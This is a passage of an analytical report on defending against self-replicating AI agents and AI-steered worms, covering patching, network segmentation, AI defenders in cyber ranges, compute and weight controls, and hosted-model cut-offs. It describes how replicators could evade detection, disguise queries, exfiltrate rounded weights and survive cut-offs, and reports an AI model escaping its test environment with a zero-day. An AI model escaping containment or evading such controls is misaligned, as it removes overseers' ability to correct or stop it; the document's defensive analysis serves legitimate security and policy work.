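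Delivering patches faster is fairly easy in principle. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* compares a fixed group of patch servers with a system in which patched machines pass the patch on. A fixed group can serve only so many machines a minute, while the number of infected machines keeps doubling. If patched machines also distribute the patch, the number of patched machines can double too. The most aggressive version is a "patching worm" that enters vulnerable machines and repairs them. A strict ban on self-copying software would outlaw it, and a hospital would be unlikely to welcome uninvited repairs to its computers. The same method is legal if owners agree in advance to let their machines accept signed updates from each other.

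Qualys argues that patching can get no faster as long as people sort the flaws, wait for a maintenance slot and sign off on the change. Abbasi proposes letting software do all of it. Qualys has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, but its data do show that four years of extra effort failed to keep up with the workload. The automatic updates that Microsoft switched on in 2004 are good evidence that removing the human step works for home computers. The case that AI can safely do the same for a bank or a power company still rests mostly on extrapolation.

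### Why installation stays slow

Many organizations don't know exactly what software they have. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that when the PHP patches came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell that it had arrived. An AI agent should be good at this kind of inventory work, so this is one of the easier delays to shorten.

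The number of flaws is another difficulty. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had found, which few companies can afford to do. Companies usually respond by concentrating on the flaws that attackers use. By Abbasi's count, companies that did this well patched 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA had listed the flaw, but that was only 12% of the total. This approach can also leave flaws unpatched that later become exploitable. In 2024, anyone ranking the PHP2Shell bugs by danger would have put them near the bottom, because nobody could exploit them. As AI gets better at writing exploits, it becomes riskier to delay patching low-ranked flaws.

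The need for downtime also slows patching, because a patch often requires a restart, and a factory control system or a hospital scanner may be in use day and night. Owners also want to test whether the patch interferes with their other programs, since an untested patch may cause the sort of damage it was meant to prevent. A faulty update can be very costly, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024. Even so, "Emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full testing cycle," Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told Reuters.

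In November 2026 a string of failures hit Microsoft, the American aviation authority, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others within a week. Experts and officials blamed hurried patching, but the evidence for this is thin. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine of the incidents and found that reports explicitly tied only one, at the National Security Agency, to a security patch, which was for PHP. A new router probably caused the aviation failure, and Workday, a payroll provider, had trouble with its backup site. The research chief of Downdetector, a service that tracks outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*. But the belief that patches cause outages can slow patching even if it is false, since a manager who has just watched a bank's payments fail may well ask for another week of tests.

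Makers can make updates less risky by releasing them in stages. They might send a patch to 1% of machines, wait a few hours, and continue only if nothing breaks. This delays the full release by perhaps a day, which is short compared with the spread of a worm that doubles every three days. The delay would be far too long against a worm that doubles every 1.2 hours, unless the patch had come out long before the worm.

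Faster patching can't protect machines that have no patch to install. The PHP Foundation fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 of the language, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix. Many servers still run the older versions. Their owners have to move to a newer one, which can mean rewriting parts of a website whose programmer left years ago. Cheap cameras and television boxes are often harder to fix, because the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. Their owners can replace them, disconnect them, or put a barrier between them and the rest of the network.

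## Barriers that hold when a patch is missing

A barrier can work regardless of the flaw, so it can protect a camera that will never get a patch or slow an attacker who has a zero-day. The usual barriers act on different steps of replication, and each has a drawback.

| Measure | What it blocks | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure default settings | The way in | Some features stay off until the owner turns them on |
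| Strong passwords and login checks | The way in, and each later jump | Staff time, and people locked out of their accounts |
| Dividing the network | Later jumps | Working out which connections the business needs, and keeping the rules up to date |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Fetching model weights, or calling a hosted model | New software fails until somebody approves its connections |
| Memory-safe programming languages | The way in, for one large class of flaws | Rewriting old programs |
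| Detection and isolation | Time before removal | Monitoring, and healthy machines cut off by mistake |
| Offline backups and manual fallbacks | No step of replication, but they limit the damage | Storage, drills, and staff who can work without computers |

### Passwords, defaults and safer languages

An AI attacker may not need a software flaw. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 attack two training networks supplied by a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. On the first, which imitated a technology company, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in 4 hours and 11 minutes. It exploited no software vulnerabilities, so perfect patching would not have stopped it. It found a login in a configuration file, then got into the network's security monitoring tools, which still had their default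 passwords.

The second network, which imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, had strong passwords and a limit on repeated login attempts. In one run, these defenses kept the attacker out for 4 hours and 39 minutes, even though the AI defending the network had put its firewall rules on the wrong computer. An earlier session of similar length, with no defender, had gained the attacker only three machines, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Over about 48 hours of attempts, the attacker took the whole network. The turning point was a shared administrator password that opened six more machines at once.

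Many owners never change factory settings, so it is easiest for the manufacturer to make them secure. A camera maker can protect every buyer by giving each camera its own random password and turning off services that most people don't need. Microsoft did much the same when it turned on the Windows firewall by default.

Organizations also misconfigure their own systems, and AI can help find these mistakes. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to search a test version of its research platform for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several real ones.

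Memory-safe languages remove a type of flaw before anyone has to find it. In a language such as C, the programmer has to remember to check the length of each message, and a missed check can allow a memory overflow like the one in the garden centers' stock program. A memory-safe language such as Rust normally checks the length automatically. If a message is too long, the program rejects it or crashes, but the attacker can't take control this way. Rewriting decades of old code is expensive, though, and a safer language doesn't protect against a stolen password.

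### Dividing the network

Suppose the garden centers put their cameras on one section of the network, the tills on a second and the office computers on a third, with a firewall between them that allows only the connections the business needs. A worm that gets in through a camera can then reach little except other cameras.

The adaptive worm in Toronto ran on a network where every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues advise defenders that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach", though they did not test this. They also recommend a "zero-trust" design, in which a machine must prove its identity and permissions for every request and gains no privileges from being inside the network. Finally, they suggest installing fewer software components on each machine, which leaves an adaptive worm fewer flaws to exploit.

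An intruder can get past an ordinary firewall between network sections by taking over a machine that the firewall trusts. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) describes a test with two users, Alice and Bob. The firewall lets Alice's computer connect to a server but blocks Bob's, so Bob breaks into Alice's computer and reaches the server from there. The researchers' system, NetZone, attaches each user's permissions to the traffic itself, so Bob's traffic is still treated as Bob's when it leaves Alice's machine. NetZone reduced the attacker's throughput to zero in all seven attacks, one of which used a zero-day. But the test had only three virtual machines, and managing permissions for thousands of hospital staff would be much harder.

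Barriers within a network need not slow it down. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) cites a study in which dividing a network into very small sections added minimal delay and lost no data. It also notes that there is no generally accepted single measure of how divided a network is. A hospital's managers may therefore find it hard to tell whether the barriers they paid for work well.

Limits on outgoing traffic hamper a replicator after it has broken in. A till has no reason to contact a hosted AI model or a public library of models, so a firewall can let it reach only the payment company. A replicator that depends on a hosted model then can't run on the till unless it relays its queries through another machine. Office computers are harder to restrict because people need email and the web, and attackers can hide data in both. In the NetZone tests, Gmail was one of the routes for stolen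 data. A strict limit can also backfire. WannaCry shut down if it could reach a certain web address, so it would have gone on encrypting files on a network that blocked the connection.

### Halving reach and halving time

Barriers and fast isolation reinforce each other because they reduce different factors in the reproduction number, R. Suppose an infected machine takes over one other every two days and runs for eight days before someone cuts it off. R is then 0.5 × 8, or 4. If barriers halve the rate of takeover and defenders isolate each machine in half the time, R falls to 0.25 × 4, or 1.

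| Defense | New machines per day | Days until isolation | R | Machines in the fifth generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Reach halved | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| Time halved | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Both halved | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, and isolation a day sooner | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

At an R of 1, each infected machine infects one other on average, and the outbreak is at the threshold between growing and dying out. Isolating machines one day sooner still lowers R to 0.75, and an outbreak then infects an average of four machines before it ends.

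Halving the number of machines a worm can reach does not always halve the number it captures. An adaptive worm can spend days on one target, so cutting its list of targets from 200 machines to 100 might hardly slow it. To reduce R, a network section has to be small enough for the worm to run out of weak machines before anyone isolates it. A larger section can still cap the outbreak, as long as nothing crosses its boundary.

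Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, derives a similar condition for a whole network. An outbreak dies out when

κ × ρ < δ

where κ is the general strength of spread, δ is the rate at which defenders isolate or clean machines, and ρ is the leading eigenvalue of the network's connections, weighted by how well barriers and patches protect each one. Halving the left side and doubling the right reduces their ratio to a quarter, as in the example.

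According to Faghani's abstract, dividing a network can do more than faster patching where a few hubs connect everything, but the results for such a network show the opposite. In a simulation of 260 systems, the outbreak covered about 84% of the network with no extra defense. Weakening every connection by 60% lowered this only to 79%, while doubling the capacity for repairs lowered it to 59%, and doing both lowered it to 55%. One likely reason is that attackers in this model can also break into each unpatched system directly, which internal barriers do not prevent. The exact percentages mean little because the inputs are assumptions, but the results are a reason not to treat barriers as a substitute for patches.

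### Noticing the intruder

Defenders can isolate a machine only after they notice something wrong with it, and today's AI attackers are often easy to detect. After Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added a defender to the company network, the AI attacker made 6,192 password guesses. Copying a model is conspicuous too. The largest model in the Palisade experiments, at 119 gigabytes, would fill a typical one-gigabit-per-second office connection for about 16 minutes. Running it then keeps a graphics processor busy, which looks odd on a machine nobody is using.

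The Toronto worm left other traces. According to Guan and colleagues, it reported back through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to captured machines and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. They warn that a criminal's version could use the administrator rights it gains to clean the logs, imitate normal traffic and set up hidden channels.

Even a worm that generates conspicuous traffic may go undetected on a network that nobody monitors. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, list four major breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes moved without timely detection, including the MOVEit attacks of 2023. They also expect a careful replicator to install its full model only where it finds idle graphics processors and to leave a few kilobytes of code everywhere else.

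Stealth usually slows a worm down, but it can still help the worm infect more machines by letting it survive longer. If a worm spreads at a third of its former speed and survives ten times as long, its reproduction number (R) more than triples. It is unclear how well current models can trade speed for stealth. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the model had no incentive to avoid them.

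### How well AI defenders do

A carefully built network that nobody is monitoring may hold out for only a few hours. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's safeguards were off, a setup error gave it a head start, and the network had no security team. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

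Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put an AI defender on their two training networks to see whether it could use those hours. It started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network and every administrator password. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organization can run on its own computers. The attacker was always Opus 4.6.

| Network and defender | First detection | Attacker contained by the defender | Machines lost without and with the defender |
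| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company, Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | No | 11 and 6 |
| Company, alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | No | 11 and 11 |
| Two organizations, Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | Yes, 16 minutes later | 16 and 0 |
| Two organizations, alias2-mini | Never | No | 16 and 0 |

On the company network, the Opus defender changed the main passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools and found a new administrator password in a record of the defender's commands. The defense still tripled the time the attacker needed, to just over 12 hours. The smaller model detected the intruder much sooner, but after four hours it changed a login setting on its own machine and locked itself out permanently.

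The researchers report in their summary that AI defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the run in which alias2-mini made no difference, and several in which the defender protected only one machine. On a simpler test network of 30 machines, for example, the attacker captured 20 hidden files with no defender and 18 to 21 with one badly placed defender. It captured none when the defense covered every machine, but the defenders did this with firewall rules that made every server unreachable and therefore of little use to its owner.

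In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposes installing AI models throughout power grids, hospitals and water systems to learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything else. Banks already detect fraudulent payments in a similar way. Nouri adds that the monitoring systems themselves need protection from tampering. A factory password that no one remembered to change, for example, could give an attacker access to them.

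The harder problem is deciding how much such a system may do without human approval. If it wrongly isolates one machine in a thousand each day, a hospital with 2,000 machines will lose two healthy ones daily. That is tolerable for office laptops but dangerous for equipment at a patient's bedside. Isolation can be quick and precise. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026), a script cut off three robots as soon as researchers marked them as infected, and the others kept working. The test did not cover detection, because the researchers chose which robots to mark.

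### Hospitals, utilities and cheap devices

Small organizations have the least money for these barriers, and often too few staff to run them. A hospital with one technician can hardly use a monitoring system that needs a team to answer its alarms. Dubber and Lazar note that divided networks and backups have long been standard advice, yet operators of critical infrastructure often neglect them because of the cost or because they trust their outer defenses. Nouri wants governments to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested tools, installation instructions and public support.

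Such organizations also have to plan for a break-in that succeeds. An offline backup is a copy of the data kept off every network, so a worm that takes over the whole network can't erase it. Dubber and Lazar imagine an AI agent attacking a country's election. It learns that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the servers and their backups eight days before. An offline copy from the previous night would have defeated the plan.

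Dubber and Lazar also recommend manual controls that let staff run water and power systems when the computers are down. They offer arguments for these controls but no measurements, and the controls help only if staff practice using them. A recent backup may contain the worm, so an organization also needs older copies.

Cheap household devices pose a different problem because their owners have little reason to act. A television box that hosts part of a replicating AI, as in Anthropic's experiment, may still play films normally while the damage falls on strangers. Makers have little reason to act either, because one that spends more on security has to charge more than its competitors.

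### Laws for makers

Britain's product security law has applied since April 29, 2024. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists three requirements for consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. The devices may not have universal default or easily guessed passwords, and their makers must publish how to report a security problem and how long, at minimum, they will provide security updates. Importers and shops also have duties. Firms that break the rules face fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, and the authorities can recall products, according to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*.

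The password rule targets the weakness that Mirai exploited, but the law has large gaps. It exempts medical devices, smart meters and most laptops and desktop computers. A maker has to state how long it will provide updates, but can choose a short period. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that the consumer group Which? wanted the law to set minimum periods for different types of product and to cover online marketplaces.

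The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further but is only partly in effect. It entered into force on December 10, 2024, and its main obligations start on December 11, 2027. Makers of hardware and software will then have to design security into their products and deal with vulnerabilities after the sale. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* adds that some products may need an outside assessment before they go on sale.

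The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Once a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the process described in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, the national team that receives a report shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. This could warn defenders there before a worm reaches them.

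Old devices will remain a weakness for years. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products already on the market before December 11, 2027 are generally exempt from the design rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. The reporting duty covers them even after the maker stops supporting them, but reporting a problem does not fix the device. Many firms may also be unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than the year before.

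Hardening therefore also needs legal compulsion, but these laws apply to firms that the authorities can identify. An inspector can buy a camera and check its password, whereas police looking for a worm's author may not know which country to search. In this respect, product laws are more like a ban on building replicating AI than a ban on releasing it.

### Living with the copies that survive

Even good laws will leave many weak machines. If only 1% of a billion connected devices stay easy to break into, a replicator could run on ten million of them, about as many as Conficker infected. A low average R across all devices would not stop the spread if R among the weak ones stayed above 1. Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders could never be sure they had found every copy, and that removing them all might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

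Defenders can limit the damage from a replicating AI without removing every copy. A replicator confined to television boxes runs a weak model very slowly. It can't shut down a hospital whose network blocks its connections. If one attack gets through, the hospital can restore its files from an offline backup.

Barriers inside a network work best against harm that requires breaking in. The cameras that the Mirai malware captured knocked large websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and no barrier inside those websites' networks would have prevented it. Surviving copies of an AI can also try each newly published flaw against every organization they can reach, so the barriers have to hold for as long as the copies last.

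## Control of computing power, model weights and hosted models

Every surviving copy of a replicating AI needs a computer that can run a model, or a provider that runs one for it. Older worms needed neither. The Slammer worm, for example, was 376 bytes long, and almost any computer it landed on could run it. An AI that carries its own model needs gigabytes of memory and a processor that can handle hundreds of queries for each target. Defenders can try to keep this hardware out of its reach.

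### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights have to be in memory while it runs. The space they take is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter. Anyone can round each parameter to half a byte, which cuts the memory the model needs to a quarter and makes it somewhat less accurate. A model with 9 billion parameters, the size of the agent that Zhou and Freeman tested on unfamiliar hardware, needs 18 gigabytes before rounding and 4.5 after. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes before rounding and 500 after.

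| Parameters | At two bytes each | At half a byte each | A machine that can hold the rounded version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | A TV box with 4 GB |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB data-center chips |

(The text the model is working on takes up memory too, perhaps another fifth and more for long texts.)

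Speed also depends on memory. A simple model has to read all its weights to write one token, so its speed can't exceed the memory's speed divided by the model's size. A laptop that reads 50 gigabytes a second can run the rounded 9-billion-parameter model at about 11 tokens per second, and a data-center chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second can run it at more than 600. The earlier estimate of nearly two days for the TV boxes assumed that a worm has to write 60,000 tokens per target. The laptop would need about an hour and a half to write that many, and the chip about 90 seconds. These are best cases, since they leave out the time the model spends reading its input. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

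### Whether computing costs limit replication

Rohlf (2024) argued in *AI Replication* that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because an agent would have to obtain processing power, memory, storage and the money to pay for them. Rohlf considered three ways an agent might do this.

The first is honest work, such as freelance programming or finding software flaws for a reward. One reward can run to tens of thousands of dollars, which Rohlf thought would pay for several months of computing. This is consistent with the rental prices in Palisade's experiments, where two data-center chips cost $5 to $8 an hour, so $20,000 would last between 100 and 170 days. But Rohlf doubted that such work would pay for training new models.

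Crime pays better, and Rohlf put the average ransom payment in 2024 at about $5 million, but noted that it also attracts the police and security researchers. Arrest would not deter an AI: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." The third way is to break into other people's machines and use them for free. An AI would have to find and exploit flaws in computers whose insides it can't inspect. Rohlf thought that no model of the time could do this, and that once models could, defenders would use the same ability to strengthen their systems. Until then, ordinary isolation methods such as virtual machines would keep agents contained.

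Results from 2026 have badly weakened the part of the argument about breaking in. The model that steered the Toronto worm ran on a single graphics processor, and the worm was designed to run on stolen machines, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing. Guan and colleagues note that earlier research had dismissed models this small as too weak to be a serious threat. They suspected that the models mostly lacked technical knowledge, so they built software that supplied the relevant facts at each step. The memory a replicator needs can therefore fall even if nobody releases a better model.

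Rohlf's *AI Replication* names an agent's escape from its own test environment as the more immediate concern, because the agent can study the code that confines it. Rohlf was right about this, as an OpenAI model used a zero-day to escape its environment in July 2026. Rohlf also called securing such agents "fairly straightforward", which looks too optimistic after that summer.

The forecast itself has not failed yet. Two years after Rohlf wrote, no complete malicious replicator had appeared, and the Toronto worm had broken into only undefended machines with known weaknesses. Costs also still matter for a replicator that must earn the money to rent its computing power. Suppose each copy earns $200 a day, pays $150 a day in rent, and needs $150 to start another copy. It saves $50 a day, so the number of copies doubles every three days. If defenders raise its daily costs to $190, doubling takes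 15 days, and at $200 growth stops. Controls on computing power can therefore work without shutting out every copy, as long as they make copying unprofitable.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A company that rents out servers can ask for proof of identity before giving a customer access to a powerful processor, as a bank does before opening an account. This stops a replicator that has only a stolen card number and an invented name, and it gives investigators a lead. The checks work only if every rental company takes part, including small ones abroad, because a replicator needs only one company that doesn't ask for proof of identity.

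A replicator can get past even a strict check. It might use a stolen identity, set up a shell company, or take over the account of a customer who passed the check years ago. It might also pay a person to sign up, or find someone who will help for free because they find a self-copying AI exciting. A check that applies only to very large rentals would miss replicators, since two chips were enough for the larger model in Palisade's tests.

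The United States has come close to requiring such checks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

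Since then, American policy has focused mainly on China. Export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips but left a gap for renting them. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. It is much weaker than the 2024 proposal, which would have made checks compulsory.

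On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting computing power. It blocks Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American AI chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments, so the details may still change.

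This rule would stop a replicator only if it happened to rent chips in the name of a restricted firm. One that posed as an ordinary American business would be unaffected. However, providers need to know who their customers are to refuse restricted ones, so the rule will probably lead to more identity checks on people who rent the strongest chips. It will probably have less effect on access to the older, cheaper processors that are good enough for a small model.

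Rules on identifying customers differ between countries, so a replicator refused service in one country can try another. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, but does not require cloud companies to identify their customers. China's Cybersecurity Law has required real names for many online services since 2017, for reasons unrelated to replication.

### Noticing stolen processor time

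A replicator that breaks into a machine does not have to pass an identity check, but somebody else is paying for the processor and may notice. Criminals have mined cryptocurrency this way for years, often on hijacked cloud accounts, and the victims tend to find out from the bill. Suppose a small firm spends $10 a day on cloud services and has set an alarm for twice that. If someone starts two data-center chips on its account at a combined $8 an hour, the alarm goes off in little more than an hour. A research laboratory that spends $50,000 a day could easily miss an extra $192 a day.

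Cloud companies can also detect when an account that has only ever hosted a website suddenly rents AI chips in another country, and pause the rental until the customer confirms it. This stops hijacked accounts, the main way around identity checks, from being used to rent chips.

Machines that people own are harder to protect than rented ones because there is no rental bill to reveal unauthorized use. A designer's office computer may have a good graphics card that sits idle every night, and an AI running on it would use too little extra electricity for anyone to notice. At companies that run AI on their own machines, the processors are always busy, so one more model looks like ordinary work.

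A replicator can also hide by taking only a tenth of a processor's time, but it then spreads more slowly. Rohlf points out that an agent running short of resources can always accept lower precision to last longer. Rounding the weights is one way to lower precision.

### Keeping the weights in

The strongest models run only on computers that their developers or cloud partners control. As long as the weights stay there, no replicator can carry such a model with it. Developers have to guard the weights against outside hackers, dishonest employees and the model itself.

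The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. The trillion-parameter model in the example takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which could be copied out in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying takes more than 18 days, long enough for somebody to notice. Those machines can still send answers to customers because text is much smaller, though a busy service would need a higher limit spread over many machines. Some AI companies have begun to introduce safeguards against copying weights out.

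A thief who can round the weights before sending them needs less than five days, and an employee can carry them out on a storage drive without using a network connection. Rohlf advises against relying on a model's ignorance of the barriers around it, since a capable agent may eventually work them out. The barriers should be simple and hold even when the model knows how they work.

A stolen frontier model would still need something like the eight-chip server, so customer checks and alarms on stolen processors would apply to it. These measures would not hinder a government that stole the weights and owned a data center. Nobody can undo the theft, because each copy of the weights works as well as the original. Developers of open-weight models give up control of the weights on the day they release them.

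### Cutting off a hosted model

Some replicators don't need to copy model weights because they use a hosted model. OpenClaw, a free agent program that became very popular in early 2026, stores what is specific to each agent in about 50 kilobytes of text files. To copy itself, such an agent rents a server, downloads the publicly available program, adds its own files and starts the copy. The larger model in Palisade's tests was more than two million times the size of those files.

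Current models could carry out these steps if the agent has an account and some money. The first few copies could run on free hosting plans. Later ones would have to pay for hosting with money from small jobs, donations or fraud. A copy that did nothing conspicuous would look like any other web program that sends queries to a model.

The greater worry is that agents could evolve. They can edit their own files, and copies whose edits help them survive will leave more copies, whether or not anyone intended it. After many rounds, the surviving agents could be much better at spreading than the original, which is a reason to act while there are few of them. The damage would probably be closer to that of computer viruses than to a takeover, mostly scams, spam and stolen computing, partly because the strongest models stay with their providers. But such agents could arrive sooner than replicators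 that carry a strong model, since they need far less skill to copy themselves.

The model's provider can disable all these copies at once, but it has to recognize their queries first. An agent can disguise its queries by splitting a suspicious task into harmless-looking pieces, or send them through a stolen customer account. Blocking everything that resembles OpenClaw would cut off many legitimate users.

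When a provider cuts off access to a model, copies that can switch to another model will survive. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and 1% have a fallback. The cut-off leaves 100, and if these double every three days, there will be 10,000 again after about 20 days. All of them will now have a fallback, so a second cut-off will be much less effective. Providers would do better to act together, but many companies host the same open-weight models, and some will not cooperate.

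Hosting companies can shut down the servers too, and banks can block the payments, though cryptocurrency payments are harder to stop. The effect may be temporary. In 2021, police in eight countries took part in an operation against Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. They seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

Governments can themselves order a company to cut off access to a hosted model. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security and was not trying to stop a replicating AI, but the order shows that a government can restrict access to a hosted model within days.

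### Finding the copies

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), written for METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes examined how well defenders could hunt down a replicator that had already spread, and found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AI agents. They calculated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying false invoices, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could get computing power by using shell companies to pass basic identity checks or by buying gaming processors in shops. After talking to specialists, the researchers concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing sites from the authorities by spreading them out and using known methods of staying anonymous.

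One objection is that a population this large would be noticed. Thousands of chips use a lot of power, and someone has to sell, deliver and install them. Stopping the fraud may be hard, but relatively few companies sell computing power in bulk, and investigators can question them. The two positions are compatible, because defenders may be able to keep a rogue population small even if they can't find every member. However, the experiments of 2026 show that hiding can be easier, because a population that runs on captured machines doesn't need to buy chips or computing power.

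If ordinary policing fails, governments have only very crude options. In a 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer assessed three that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the internet, and releasing a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer found significant limitations and risks in each.

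An electromagnetic pulse would hit hospitals along with the replicator. An internet shutdown would stop copies from reaching new machines, but it would also keep patches from reaching those machines, and existing copies could keep running. A hunter AI that spreads from machine to machine is itself a replicating AI, and its makers could lose control of it too. Small replicators on household devices make all three options look worse, since their copies would be scattered among the machines that everyone else depends on.

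Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), calls for emergency plans for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI. Such plans could specify which official may ask a cloud company to close accounts, and whom to call at night. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise of October 2025, participants played a meeting of top American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. Control over hosted models would help with this, since a provider may have records of the account that sent the first query, while an open-weight model on a stolen machine leaves no such record.

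In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher says the second kind calls for immediate investment in resilience, to restrict what an AI can attack. A government can't know beforehand which kind it will face, and this is an argument for investing before any replicator gets loose.

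### Where the controls stop reaching

These controls mix prohibition and hardening. Traffic limits around the weights and alerts for unusual bills are hardening, while the Commerce rule is a prohibition because it forbids a transaction and relies on legal penalties. Customer checks combine both, since the law requires companies to perform them and the checks themselves obstruct the replicator.

How much they achieve depends on where the model runs.

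| Replicator | Customer checks | Alarms on stolen processors | Protection of weights | Provider cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small agent calling a hosted model | Only if it rents its server | Little effect, as it uses so little | No effect | Strong, until it switches models |
| Stolen frontier model | Strong, unless the thief owns a data center | Strong on hijacked cloud accounts | Strong, before the theft | No effect |
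| Open-weight model on data-center chips | Strong if it rents | Moderate | No effect | No effect |
| Small open-weight model on home devices | No effect | Weak | No effect | No effect |

The controls are strongest for large models in large clouds, where a few companies own the hardware and can see who uses it. Small open-weight models are becoming harder to control this way. Steering a worm on real networks may now take a model with a trillion parameters, which needs an eight-chip server. If a model with 27 billion parameters can do the same job in a few years, a gaming computer will be enough, and no government keeps a list of those. Anthropic's TV boxes were slow, but they suggest that the hardware needed could become cheaper still.

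Better chips in ordinary devices also make computing power harder to control. People want their phones and laptops to run AI without an internet connection, so manufacturers are adding memory and faster processors. A replicating AI could use that hardware too. Laws could require these devices to resist intruders, but a limit on how much computing power an ordinary person may own would be far harder to pass or enforce than checks on people who rent servers.

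## Whether defenders get the AI capabilities first

Controls on computing power will not stop every replicator, least of all one that runs a small open-weight model on home computers. How far such a replicator gets depends partly on how many security flaws it can exploit, and AI can help people repair flaws as well as exploit them. The defense-dominance view holds that advances in AI will on balance help defenders more than attackers. If this view is right, hardening will work better as AI improves, and a ban on replicating AI will matter less.

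### The case for defense dominance

A software company can search its own program for flaws before anyone outside has a copy. It has the source code and the people who wrote it, and it can delay the release to keep searching. An attacker starts later and often has only the finished program. If both use equally good AI, the company should find most of the flaws first.

Repairs also last, because once somebody fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it against any future copy of the program. And because any one version contains a finite number of flaws, a good enough search could find nearly all of them.

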